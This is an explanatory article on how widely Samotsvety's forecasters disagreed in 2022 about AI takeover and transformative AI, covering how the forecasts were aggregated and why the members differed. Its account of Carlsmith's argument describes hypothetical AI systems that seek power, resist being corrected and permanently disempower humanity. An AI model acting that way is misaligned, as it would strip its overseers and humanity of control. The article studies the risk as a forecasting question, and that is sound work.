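# How Far Apart Samotsvety's Forecasters Were on AI Risk in 2022, and What Became of the Spread

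## What did Samotsvety ask its members in 2022, and what did it publish?

Samotsvety is a forecasting group whose members put probabilities on future events and track how accurate they were. In September 2022 it published its members' combined forecasts of when AI will transform the world and how likely that is to end in catastrophe. The main forecast was a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend would permanently take power from humanity. That figure combined the answers of eleven people, one of whom gave 3% and another 91.5%.

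A forecaster at 3% considers takeover a remote danger worth some precautions, while one at 91.5% expects it unless something unusual prevents it. The headline figure of 25% matches neither view, and because the group released no table of individual answers, outsiders couldn't tell how many members were close to it.

### The group and its record

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety as a team on CSET-Foretell, a forecasting platform later renamed INFER. Forecasters on such platforms answer questions that will have a definite answer by a set date, and are scored once that answer is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Foretell ranked teams by a relative version, which compares a forecaster's score with other people's.

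By that measure the three won easily. According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, they came first in 2020 with −0.912, against −0.062 for the runner-up, and first again in 2021 with −3.259, against −0.889. The platform's "Pro Forecasters" scored −0.267 in 2021. The blogger Scott Alexander chose to trust Samotsvety on the risk of nuclear war, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) that the team had won "by an absolutely obscene margin".

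None of this tests a forecast about 2100, because the group earned its scores on questions that resolved soon enough to be scored. Skill at those questions may or may not carry over to questions about the end of the century. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Nick Beckstead and colleagues (2022) made the same reservation about superforecasters, the people whom the company Good Judgment certifies as its best performers. They wrote that superforecasters' superior record covers only "shorter-term events". Four of the eleven people in the AI survey were certified superforecasters by 2023.

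The founders recruited new members mostly from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and a few from INFER and Metaculus, looking for strong track records and sensible comments. They added some others through people they knew, which Lifland acknowledged made the group lean further towards effective altruism (EA) than it otherwise would have. EA is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as the greatest threat to humanity's long-term future. This lean could skew a survey about AI risk, so Lifland tried to allow for it when he reported the results.

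### How the survey came about

The survey grew out of Eli Lifland's book review *My take on What We Owe the Future*, published on 1 September 2022. Lifland thought the philosopher William MacAskill's estimate of around a 3% chance of misaligned AI takeover this century was much too low. One of his reasons was Samotsvety's discussion of Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He had expected "tons of skepticism" from the group, but almost everyone seemed to give at least a 5% chance that AI systems would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%.

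The review also included a Samotsvety forecast of whether economic growth would stagnate this century. Five members had answered, with an aggregate of 5% and a range of 1% to 10%. The next day Peter Wildeford, another forecaster, asked in the comments whether the group could also share its numbers on AI. Lifland replied that the existing AI forecasts had problems: they ran to 2070 rather than 2100, some people had missed sessions, and nobody had recorded the data very well. He promised to try to get updated forecasts within about a week, and he published them a week later.

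By then the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had separately asked the group for forecasts on three questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Lifland put those and Wildeford's two into surveys for the members. The five questions overlap but don't quite match because they came from two sources.

### The five questions

| Question | Assumes no earlier catastrophe? | Aggregate, all eleven | Aggregate, the five who were not highly-engaged EAs before joining | Lowest and highest answer |
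|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | Yes | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | Yes | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | No | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | No | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | No | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

Lifland calculated the aggregate for each question by dropping the lowest and the highest answer, then taking the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability of 25% means odds of 0.25 to 0.75, or 1 to 3.

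He listed five members in a separate column to account for the group's EA lean. Most of the five had barely engaged with EA before they joined Samotsvety, and one shared EA's outlook without taking part in the community. Several had become more involved since. Their estimates of both risks were well below the full group's, but they rated transformative AI by 2100 slightly more likely.

"Transformative AI" (TAI) is a term from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition covers any system that has this effect, whatever its design.

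The Foundation also defines AGI by its effects, but it sets the threshold with a thought experiment. Beckstead and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a world where some computer program can do any job any human can do for $25 an hour or less, and where AI runs and staffs entire companies. Under this definition, AGI has arrived once AI systems drive a transformation as profound as the one that world would see, even if they don't replace every worker. AI that causes human extinction counts automatically, whatever happens to economic output beforehand.

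Lifland's first two questions told members to assume that no catastrophe came first. Members were to estimate the chance of TAI by 2100 "barring pre-TAI catastrophe", meaning that no nuclear war, pandemic or other disaster derails civilisation before TAI arrives. The takeover question had the same condition, with "APS-AI" in place of "TAI". The Foundation's three questions had no such condition, so a member who feared an engineered pandemic in the 2040s had to lower their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2100 to account for it.

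This makes the two century-long timing questions less alike than they look, and the ranges give some idea of the difference. Someone put TAI by 2100 at 99.5%, but no one put AGI by 2100 above 80%. The same eleven people answered both questions, so at least one member's answer must have dropped by 19.5 points or more from the first to the second. If that person treated TAI and AGI as much the same thing, the drop implies about a one-in-five chance that another disaster happens first. They may instead have thought the Foundation's bar was higher, or given the second question less thought.

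The two risk questions differ even more. The 25% includes futures where nobody builds the relevant AI before 2100, so no takeover can happen. For the 38%, members had to assume that AGI exists by 2070. Dividing the 25% by the 81% for TAI gives about a 31% chance of takeover if the technology does arrive, which would account for a little under half of the gap. This is only a rough guide, because it treats the aggregates as one person's beliefs. The missing proviso probably matters little here, since a world that has built AGI has mostly escaped earlier disasters.

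The Foundation's question also covered a wider range of outcomes. It counted any existential catastrophe caused by AI, with no deadline, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. People using obedient AI to do something irreversible would count, even if no AI took over. Lifland called this a "non-negligible consideration" in his own answer and guessed that several others felt the same, though he still put most of his weight on misaligned takeover.

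The Foundation had views of its own. Two weeks after the survey appeared, its grant-making programme, the Future Fund, announced prizes for work that changed its mind on nearly the same three propositions. Beckstead and colleagues, MacAskill among them, listed the starting positions, which were Beckstead's personal probabilities: 15% for extinction or something comparably bad through loss of control, given AGI by 2070; 20% for AGI by January 2043; and 60% for AGI by 2100. Samotsvety's aggregates were higher on all three, although on the first its members were answering the broader question. The Fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved its 15% down to 7% or up to 35%. Samotsvety's eleven members, at 4% to 98%, already had people beyond both marks. (FTX went bankrupt later that year, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably go unpaid.)

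### What the group kept back

Samotsvety did not say who gave any of the extreme answers, including the 3% and the 91.5%. Lifland thanked ten people for making forecasts: his co-founders Yagudin and Sempere, and eight later recruits, Jonathan Mann, Tolga Bilge, Pablo Stafforini, Molly Hickman, Alex Lyzhov, Juan Cambeiro, Greg Justice and Jared Leibowich. With Lifland, that makes eleven, so the list of participants is complete. He did not say which five members made up the separate column or give the range of their answers, so the 3% could have come from one of those five or from one of the other participants.

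He also didn't publish the forecasters' reasons, explaining that they were short of time and that rationales might follow in a later post. The missing reasons are a larger gap than the missing names, because two people can give the same number for different reasons. One forecaster might say 3% because they doubt that AI will ever be capable enough to take over, while another might expect very capable AI but think it will be easy to control. Evidence that should change the first forecaster's estimate might not change the second's.

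Most members had read Carlsmith's report, and those with less time had skimmed it or watched a recorded presentation. The group went through it section by section over a few weekly meetings. About five members also had what Lifland called "some level of AI expertise". He gave his own background as an example. He had researched adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with doctored inputs) in his last year as an undergraduate, then worked at Ought, an organisation that applied AI to open-ended reasoning. Samotsvety also lists Lyzhov as a doctoral student in machine learning. The other participants included a philosopher by training, an epidemiology student and someone who worked in finance. The group was well prepared by the standards of public forecasting, but few of its members were specialists.

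In his personal ranking of AI risk forecasts, Lifland put Samotsvety's aggregates second, behind individuals with excellent judgement who had spent a very long time on the subject, such as Carlsmith. He ranked aggregates of superforecasters below Samotsvety's, but admitted he was biased on that comparison.

### Carlsmith's argument and Lifland's numbers

The "APS" in the takeover question is Carlsmith's abbreviation for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, and an APS system has all three. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It does agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model represents with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining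 and keeping power over humans.

Carlsmith worries that power will usually help such a system reach its final objective, whatever that objective is. If the objective is bad, people will face an adversary that tries to stop them from correcting it. He broke the argument into six premises, each assuming the earlier ones, so multiplying their probabilities gives the probability that all six hold. He estimated this at about 5% by 2070, then raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

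Lifland is the only member whose figures appear in the survey post. He gave a 35% chance of takeover and an 80% chance of TAI, both by 2100. He had reached the 35% in his review by working through Carlsmith's six steps with 2100 in place of Carlsmith's earlier date.

| Step, each assuming the ones above it | Lifland's probability |
|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2100 | 80% |
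| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 85% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 75% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 90% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 80% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

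The product is just under 35%. His review originally said 40% because he left out one of the 80% factors when multiplying, got 44%, and then lowered it. A commenter caught the error three days before the survey came out.

Modest differences at each step multiply into a large difference in the final estimate, even when no single step looks alarming or reassuring. Putting all six steps at 60% gives a result below 5%, while putting them all at 98% gives about 89%. Two members could therefore accept the same six-step structure and still end up near opposite ends of the published range.

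Lifland intended the 35% to take other people's views into account, and he wrote that the discussions at Samotsvety had shifted him somewhat. He also wrote that, with further thought and discussion, he could see himself ending up anywhere from 10% to 90%.

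## How far apart were the members, and how were their numbers combined?

Lifland's uncertainty about his own forecast spanned 80 percentage points, almost as much as the disagreement across the whole group, which spanned 88.5. But percentage points understate differences near the ends of the scale. A drop from 10% to 3% is only seven points, yet it cuts the risk by more than two thirds.

Odds capture such changes better. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9 and a 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1, so the odds at the two ends of Lifland's personal range differ by a factor of 81. The odds at the ends of the group's range differ by a factor of about 350.

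### The spread in odds

| Question | Odds at the lowest answer | Odds at the highest answer | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 0.042 | 49 | about 1,200 |
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 0.031 | 10.8 | about 350 |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 0.82 | 199 | about 240 |
| AGI within 20 years | 0.11 | 2.3 | 21 |
| AGI by 2100 | 0.82 | 4 | about 5 |

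The last column shows how much evidence it would take to move someone from the lowest forecast to the highest. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. Moving the member at 3% up to 91.5% would take evidence about 350 times more likely if a takeover is coming than if it isn't.

The two members' odds on TAI differ by a factor of about 240, mostly because they gave very different chances that TAI would not arrive. The member at 45% left a 55% chance of that, which is 110 times the 0.5% left by the member at 99.5%. The higher probability that TAI would arrive is only 2.2 times the lower one, and multiplying 2.2 by 110 gives the ratio of about 240.

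Each of these ratios depends on just two people. If the member at 99.5% had said 95%, the ratio for TAI would have been 23, about the same as for AGI within 20 years. If the highest answer for catastrophe had been 90% rather than 98%, the ratio would have fallen from about 1,200 to about 200. The ranges show that at least two members disagreed profoundly, but not how far apart a typical pair was.

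### Where the other nine stood

The aggregates narrow this down, though much more for some questions than for others. On AGI by 2100, the nine middle answers averaged 73%, and none was above 80%. At most three of the nine could have been at 60% or below, because with four at 60% the average would be below 73% even if the other five were all at 80%. So at least seven of the eleven members were above 60%, including the one with the highest answer, which is not among the middle nine.

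The takeover figures are far less informative. The published aggregate would be the same if all nine people said 25%, if six said 50% and three said 3.6%, or if five said 5% and four said 77%. A majority could therefore have put the chance of takeover at 50%, or at 5% or less.

Such lopsided splits are possible but probably didn't happen. Lifland told a reader in the comments that "in a few cases" there were one or two outliers at each end, with the rest relatively close together, but he didn't say which questions he meant. His own 35% was somewhat above the group's aggregate. A few days later, in *Forecasting thread*, Lifland (2022) put his overall chance of existential catastrophe from AI at about 50%. That was also above the group's 38%, although his estimate, unlike the group's, didn't assume AGI by 2070.

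The forecast of the member who gave 99.5% for TAI by 2100 but at most 80% for AGI is harder to interpret. If a roughly 20% chance of some earlier disaster explains the whole drop, this member was more pessimistic than the group, whose aggregates fell only from 81% to 73%, which suggests about a 10% chance.

A stricter definition of AGI could explain part of the drop instead, although the Future Fund thought that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress would probably meet it. The definitions made little difference to Lifland, who gave 80% for TAI and, setting aside earlier catastrophes, 80% for AGI by 2100.

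### From eleven answers to one

Dropping the lowest and highest answers, as Lifland did, is known as trimming. To get the geometric mean of the other nine, he had to turn each probability p into odds, o = p / (1 − p), multiply the nine odds together and take the ninth root:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × o₉)^(1/9)

The pooled probability is O / (1 + O). Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result and makes the arithmetic easier. The log-odds of a probability p are L = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, −1.10 at 25% and +1.10 at 75%.

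With nine answers in the average, each one matters quite a lot. If one middle forecaster multiplied their odds of takeover by ten and stayed within the range, the aggregate would rise from 25% to 30%. The group's nuclear forecasts had the same problem. In its October update, Samotsvety (2022) corrected an aggregation error and added that the results were "fairly sensitive" to each forecast because there were so few.

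The dropped answers have almost no influence on the aggregate. If the lowest takeover forecast had been one in a million instead of 3%, the aggregate would still have been 25%. Dropping them protects the result from a careless or eccentric answer, but it also discards most of what an unusually well-informed person might add.

Trimming had made a large difference six months earlier, when Samotsvety (2022) estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London within the next month. The eight forecasters, five of them from the group, gave answers from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Dropping the highest and lowest answers raised the aggregate from 3.1 micromorts to 24, and the group used 24 because the outliers were so extreme.

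### Putting the dropped answers back

Lifland didn't publish untrimmed aggregates for the AI survey, but anyone can work them out. He confirmed in the comments that the published ranges include the answers he dropped. Nine times the trimmed average gives the total log-odds of the middle nine, so adding the two extremes and dividing by eleven gives the average for everyone:

L(all) = (9 × L(trimmed) + L(lowest) + L(highest)) / 11

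For takeover, the log-odds are −1.099 for the published 25%, −3.476 for the lowest answer and +2.376 for the highest. The formula gives (−9.891 − 3.476 + 2.376) / 11, or −0.999, which is a probability of about 27%. Because Lifland rounded the 25%, the exact result could be from 26.5% to 27.3%. Rounding makes the results for the other questions uncertain by a similar margin, about half a percentage point either way.

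| Question | Published, nine answers | Recovered, all eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 27% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 84% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 42% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 32% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 72% |

Trimming lowered both risk estimates because, on each question, the highest answer was further from the average in log-odds than the lowest was. It changed the estimate by four points or less on every question.

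The recovered figures cover the same eleven people on every question, whereas trimming may have removed different members on different questions. The 81% for TAI and the 73% for AGI by 2100 may therefore not describe the same nine people. With everyone included, the gap between the two grows from 8 points to 12. If earlier disasters explain the whole gap, the group gave such disasters about a 15% chance, closer to the 20% implied by the member at 99.5%.

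### Arithmetic or geometric?

The kind of average affects the combined forecast more than the trimming does. The individual answers remain private, so this example uses an invented set: 3%, 8%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50%, 60% and 91.5%. The set matches the published range and aggregate for takeover, but many other sets would too.

| Way of combining the invented answers | Result |
|---|---|
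| Geometric mean of odds, trimmed | 25% |
| Geometric mean of odds, all eleven | 27% |
| Median | 25% |
| Arithmetic mean of the probabilities | 32% |

If the lowest invented forecaster said 0.01% instead of 3%, the median and the trimmed figure would not change, and the arithmetic mean would fall slightly to 31%. The untrimmed geometric mean would fall from 27% to 18%.

In its nuclear forecast, Samotsvety cited a forum post by Jaime Sevilla, *When pooling forecasts, use the geometric mean of odds*, for its choice of average. Sevilla considers the geometric mean's sensitivity to extreme answers an advantage. If one expert says 10% and a better-informed one says 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it stays there if the second expert says 0.01% instead. The geometric mean of odds falls from 1% to 0.3%, which reflects the second expert's greater confidence.

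His main evidence is a 2014 test by Ville Satopää and five co-authors, who pooled answers from 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had better Brier scores than either the arithmetic mean or the median. A commenter, Simon M, then tested about 850 resolved Metaculus questions and found the same order, with scores of 0.116 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than changing the averaging method. Half of those questions had 78 or more forecasters, and all had already resolved, so this is fairly weak evidence about how to pool eleven guesses about 2100.

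Sevilla's post also makes a theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds, which is that it gives the same result whether people update on shared evidence before or after their forecasts are pooled. This property is called external Bayesianity. Suppose two people put an event at 10% and 50%, and then both learn something that triples their odds. They move to 25% and 75%, and the geometric mean of their new odds is equivalent to 50%. Pooling first gives 25%, and tripling those odds also gives 50%. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, updating first gives 50%, but pooling first gives 30%, which then becomes 56%. One objection is that new evidence should also change how much one trusts each person, depending on who predicted it, and a rule that always weights them equally ignores this.

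An "extremised" version did better still in the 2014 test. It raises the pooled odds to a power above 1, on the theory that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and so stays too close to 50%. A power of 1.5 would cut Samotsvety's 25% for takeover to 16% and raise its 81% for TAI to 90%. The theory doesn't suit this survey well, because most members had read the same report and many had discussed it together. Samotsvety was also wary of added complexity. For its nuclear forecast, the group chose not to use a newer method of Sevilla's that it hadn't fully understood and thought more prone to overfitting (fitting quirks of past data).

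*Average probabilities, not log odds* takes the opposite side. Its example has three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, so the total is 97.5% instead of 100%. Rescaling the three numbers would fix the total, but then the forecast for one event would depend on whether anyone had asked about the others.

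Samotsvety's yes-or-no questions avoid the simplest form of this problem, because the pooled chances of "yes" and "no" always add to 100%. The problem can still affect comparisons between questions. Subtracting the 32% for AGI within 20 years from the 73% for AGI by 2100 gives 41% for the years in between, but pooling the members' own answers for those years might have given a different number.

The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on Sevilla's post, was more concerned about decisions. He imagined a choice between a sure payoff of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 if it succeeds. One expert puts the chance of success at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 if their estimates are combined by the arithmetic mean, which makes it the better choice, but only about 5 by the geometric mean. If the lower estimate drops to one in a billion, the gamble is the worse choice by the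 geometric mean even for a prize a thousand times larger. Ord thought this was crazy, given that the other expert still sees a 10% chance.

Nuño Sempere, one of Samotsvety's founders, said in response to another of Ord's examples that decent forecasters almost never disagree so wildly. If they did, he would suspect that one had inside information or that something had gone badly wrong. But the highest and lowest answers in Samotsvety's London forecast differed by a factor of about a million.

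Ord didn't think the arithmetic mean was always right either. If two experts put an institution's yearly chance of collapse at 10% and 0.1%, he would average the expected lifespans those estimates imply, 10 years and 1,000 years. He also gave a case where every average fails. A dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the king wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each gives the third a 50% chance of winning. If either held the king, they would have said 0%, so the third player must have it, and the right answer is 100%.

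Sevilla conceded part of the point. He now recommends the arithmetic mean when forecasts come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and the geometric mean of odds when each forecaster has already weighed everything they know. Samotsvety's members seem closer to the second case, and Lifland explicitly took other people's views into account in his 35% estimate.

Because the answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%, a reader might still conclude that one member has the right picture of AI risk, with no way to tell which. For that reader, the appropriate way to combine the forecasts is the arithmetic mean of all eleven answers. Its exact value is unknown, but the published figures put it between 29% and about 42%. It would be 29% if all nine middle members had said 25%, and any disagreement among those nine would make it higher.

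## Why did the members disagree, and what did readers make of it?

The comments under the Samotsvety post give a few of the reasons behind the eleven members' forecasts, and Nuño Sempere gave more in an essay four months later.

### The exchange over the ranges

One reader said the ranges seemed wide and asked whether this was normal for hard questions about technology several decades away. Lifland's impression was that it was normal. He thought large differences often came from deep disagreements in intuition that are very hard to resolve, and gave the "MIRI conversations" as an example. These were debates, published from late 2021, between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who think advanced AI will very probably destroy humanity, and others who are less pessimistic.

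*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives this view some support. The median pair of sceptical and concerned forecasters differed by 22.7 percentage points on the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The researchers looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that might bring the two sides together. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the gap by about 1.2 points.

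Lifland also said that a narrow range would have made him worry about herding, where forecasters drift towards each other's answers. This was a real risk because the members had spent weeks discussing Carlsmith's report together. Their forecasts still included both a 3% and a 91.5%, which is some evidence that nobody felt obliged to agree, though we can infer little from it about the other nine members. A superforecaster in the comments said he didn't know how Samotsvety handled "independent elicitation before discussion", meaning whether members wrote down their numbers before hearing anyone else's.

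Another commenter pointed out that even one person's estimate can vary a lot. Carlsmith had admitted in a footnote that his own ranged from about 1% to 10%, a factor of 11 in odds, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Two people with identical views could differ by that much if they answered the survey on different days. That is far less than the factor of 350 between Samotsvety's extremes, but it could explain much of the difference between two members nearer the middle.

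Lifland's range of 10% to 90% expressed a different kind of doubt, about where he might settle after more thought. William Kiely pressed him on this in a separate exchange, recorded in *All of elifland's Comments + Replies*. Kiely suspected that if a hundred reasonable people spent a thousand years thinking about the evidence available today, their answer could be very different from 35%. If so, he argued, Lifland's number might reflect arguments Lifland hadn't yet come across more than any real unpredictability in the world. On that view, the members disagreed partly because each had seen only part of the case.

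One reader suggested a histogram of the individual forecasts, and another asked how uncertain each forecaster was about their own number. Lifland said a future post might include something on uncertainty, and he quoted his own intervals from the book review. He was far less sure what transformative AI (TAI) would do than whether it would arrive. His interval for TAI by 2100 ran from 60% to 90%, so the odds at its ends differ by a factor of 6, compared with 81 for takeover.

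### Arrival or danger?

The same pattern appears when the group is split in two. Lifland published separate aggregates for the five members who were not highly-engaged EAs before joining. He gave none for the other six, but the figures for all eleven allow an estimate:

L(six) = (11 × L(all) − 5 × L(five)) / 6

L(all) is the log-odds of the recovered aggregate for all eleven. For takeover, this gives (−10.99 + 9.08) / 6, or −0.32, a probability of about 42%.

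| Question | The five, published | The other six, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 14% | 42% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 86% | 82% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 23% | 60% |
| AGI within 20 years | 26% | 38% |
| AGI by 2100 | 77% | 66% |

The estimates assume that the five's aggregates would be the same without trimming, which matters because trimming leaves only three of the five answers. If the five's untrimmed figure for takeover were 10%, the six's would be 50%, and if it were 20%, the six's would be 34%, so the six are well above the five in either case.

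The two groups roughly agree on whether the technology will exist by 2100, and the five are if anything more confident that it will. But the five expect it somewhat later, with a lower chance of AGI in the first 20 years. The groups differ much more on whether AI would then take over. Dividing each group's probability of takeover by its probability of transformative AI gives the chance of takeover if transformative AI arrives, which is about 16% for the five and about 51% for the six.

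Closeness to EA may have made the six more worried, or the worry may have come first, since people who already fear AI have a reason to join a movement that works on it. The six may also have read more of the arguments and found them good. The split leaves much of the disagreement unexplained, because the odds of takeover for the six are only about 4.5 times those for the five, and the range across the whole group is much wider.

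### Sempere's doubts

In January 2023, Sempere gave the fullest sceptical account by any member, which he called a "highly personal skepticism braindump". He still thought the risk from AI was important, but he questioned very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, and wanted to work out why they made him uneasy.

Sempere's first reason was that he distrusted long chains of reasoning built from imprecise concepts. Estimates built step by step, like Carlsmith's, tend to come out lower. Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that this is a bias in the method, because disaster can happen in many ways. Sempere felt social pressure to accept that argument outright, but he preferred to give some weight to Soares's view and some to the possibility that catastrophe needs several separate steps.

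Sempere also thought the concepts themselves might be out of date. Much of the early work on AI risk began in the 2000s, before deep learning came to dominate the field. The arguments he had absorbed seemed to be about something like AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, or a far stronger version of Eurisko, an early program that could modify its own rules. Such a system might have alien values, seek to dominate the world and plot expertly against its makers. He wasn't sure how many of these worries applied to the systems companies were building.

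He had a related complaint about arguments that consider the limiting case of an arbitrarily powerful system. He agreed that such a system would be very dangerous and that continued progress would eventually lead to one. But he doubted that people could infer much from this about the next few decades, since the dangers might first appear in weaker forms. People might also adapt to AGI, as they did to electricity. His example of sound reasoning that runs into trouble was the land value tax. In theory it distorts nobody's decisions, because nobody can make more land, but in practice someone has to measure what the land is worth, which can introduce inefficiency.

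Sempere stressed selection effects most. A small, clever community had spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into arguments that it isn't. He quoted at length, without naming the speakers, from a discussion in which Samotsvety members compared the situation to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full-time defending Christianity than attacking it, so a fair-minded visitor may find that the defenders have an answer to everything. Similarly, someone whose first reaction to AI risk is that it can't be more than one in a million will probably move on to something else and never develop the case against it. The members named neuroscientists, machine-learning engineers and policy specialists as people who might be dropping out in this way.

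The same discussion included some limits to this point. Supporters of evolution also built up large stocks of rebuttals to creationists, and they were right, and new scientific theories often start with a few enthusiasts. Sempere mentioned that other members had offered counterarguments, but he didn't reproduce them. He also conceded that his essay was partly a reaction to views from 2016 to 2019 that perhaps nobody still held.

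He suggested that Samotsvety separate what a model implies from how far to trust the model. Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 35% risk, and the forecaster gives the model half the weight and would otherwise put the risk at 5%. The overall estimate is then 20%. Two members could agree about the model and still give very different estimates because one trusts this kind of reasoning more.

Sempere put the probability of APS systems becoming possible and affordable by 2070 at about 40%, and the probability of doom at about 10%. He thought probabilities of 70% or 80% for an AI catastrophe "within our lifetimes" were "probably just incorrect". Four months earlier, a member of his group had given a 91.5% probability of AI takeover by 2100.

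His readers disagreed about the selection argument. One commenter argued in a long reply that an imbalance of effort matters less in a mature field, because ten times the effort helps more in finding the tenth argument than the thousandth. The same commenter thought deep learning had made the danger worse, since developers have little control over what happens inside the systems they train. The commenter took the weakness of current systems as a reason to expect AGI later, but not as a reason to expect it to be safe.

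Writing in a personal capacity, a commenter who worked at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people in EA, said they found the worried experts persuasive but lowered the experts' estimates to about 5% for reasons like Sempere's. Another reader asked why people who do this stop at 5% and hardly ever at 0.1%, and suspected that 5% stood in for "can't rule it out". If people often choose small probabilities this way, a forecaster's 3% may carry less information than its precision suggests.

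### Lifland's route to 50%

A week after the survey, Lifland had explained his more pessimistic figure of about 50% for existential catastrophe from AI, a broader outcome than the takeover he put at 35%. He divided the good outcomes into three:

- 10%: aligning AI (getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend) turns out to be fairly easy, and common-sense safety work is enough.
- 20%: researchers solve the problem mainly through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AI systems in aligning stronger ones.
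- 20%: the technical work is again hard, but governance and coordination slow development down enough to leave plenty of time for studying systems that are useful and not yet too dangerous.

Sempere hoped that dangers might show up in milder forms first. Lifland allowed for something similar in his third group of outcomes, but there it helps only if people coordinate and use the time well. He put just a 10% probability on worlds where ordinary precautions suffice.

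He then estimated the risk for different arrival dates. Longer timelines would allow more time for technical research and for building up the field of AI safety. He was less sure that they would help governance, because the leading developers by then might be people who cared less about alignment. But he thought delay would probably still help slightly on balance, because there would be more warning shots.

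Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, told readers in October that the exercise had become a Metaculus question, where anyone with an account can compare their own view. The right-hand column below gives the forecasts that Metaculus (2022) lists for each arrival period.

| When AGI arrives | Lifland's chance of arrival then | Lifland's risk | Metaculus risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 50% |
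| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 50% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 28% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 16% |
| After 2060 (Metaculus: 2060 to 2099) | 38% | 45% | 15% |

Weighting Lifland's risk for each period by his chance that AGI arrives in that period gives an overall risk of 50.45%. His arrival chances add up to 100%, so he gave no probability to AGI never arriving. His figures for the first four periods imply a risk of about 54% if AGI arrives by 2060, which is the closest comparison to the group's 38% if AGI arrives by 2070.

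Metaculus users gave estimates of AI risk that were close to Lifland's for AGI that arrives before 2030 and far below his for AGI that arrives after 2040. They seem to have believed that the extra decades would remove most of the danger, whereas Lifland thought they would remove only a modest part of it.

### Samotsvety against other forecasters

One reader had asked why Samotsvety was so gloomy, because a different set of Metaculus questions, about global catastrophes, implied a risk from AI of only 2% to 2.5%. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, similarly gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

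Both numbers are slightly below Samotsvety's lowest answer for takeover, 3%. The events differ, since AI could take power without killing a tenth of humanity, or vice versa. Even so, a typical member of Samotsvety would have looked very pessimistic in the XPT. The odds implied by the group's 25% are about 15 times those implied by 2.13%. This gap between aggregates is large, but much smaller than the factor of 350 between two Samotsvety members. The individual superforecasters will have varied too, so their extremes may well have overlapped with Samotsvety's.

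Lifland gave Metaculus little weight on AI. Anyone can join the site, which rewards quick forecasts on many questions, and he guessed that fewer than 20% of those forecasting on AI had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. Metaculus also publishes a forecast that gives more weight to its better forecasters, but Lifland noted that it scored only slightly higher than the ordinary community forecast on yes-or-no questions (0.438 against 0.426, where higher is better). Another commenter mentioned an old joke that people who forecast that the world won't end can't lose points for being wrong, because nobody will be left to score them.

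He had less evidence for his case against the superforecasters. He, Sempere and Yagudin had taken three of the top four places on INFER, ahead of every superforecaster there. He also cited two superforecaster predictions that he had publicly doubted in advance. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, superforecasters put the chance of no invasion at 84%, while he put it at 55%. During the Delta wave of COVID-19, they gave a 14% chance that a seven-day measure of daily cases would pass 140,000, and it peaked at about 150,000.

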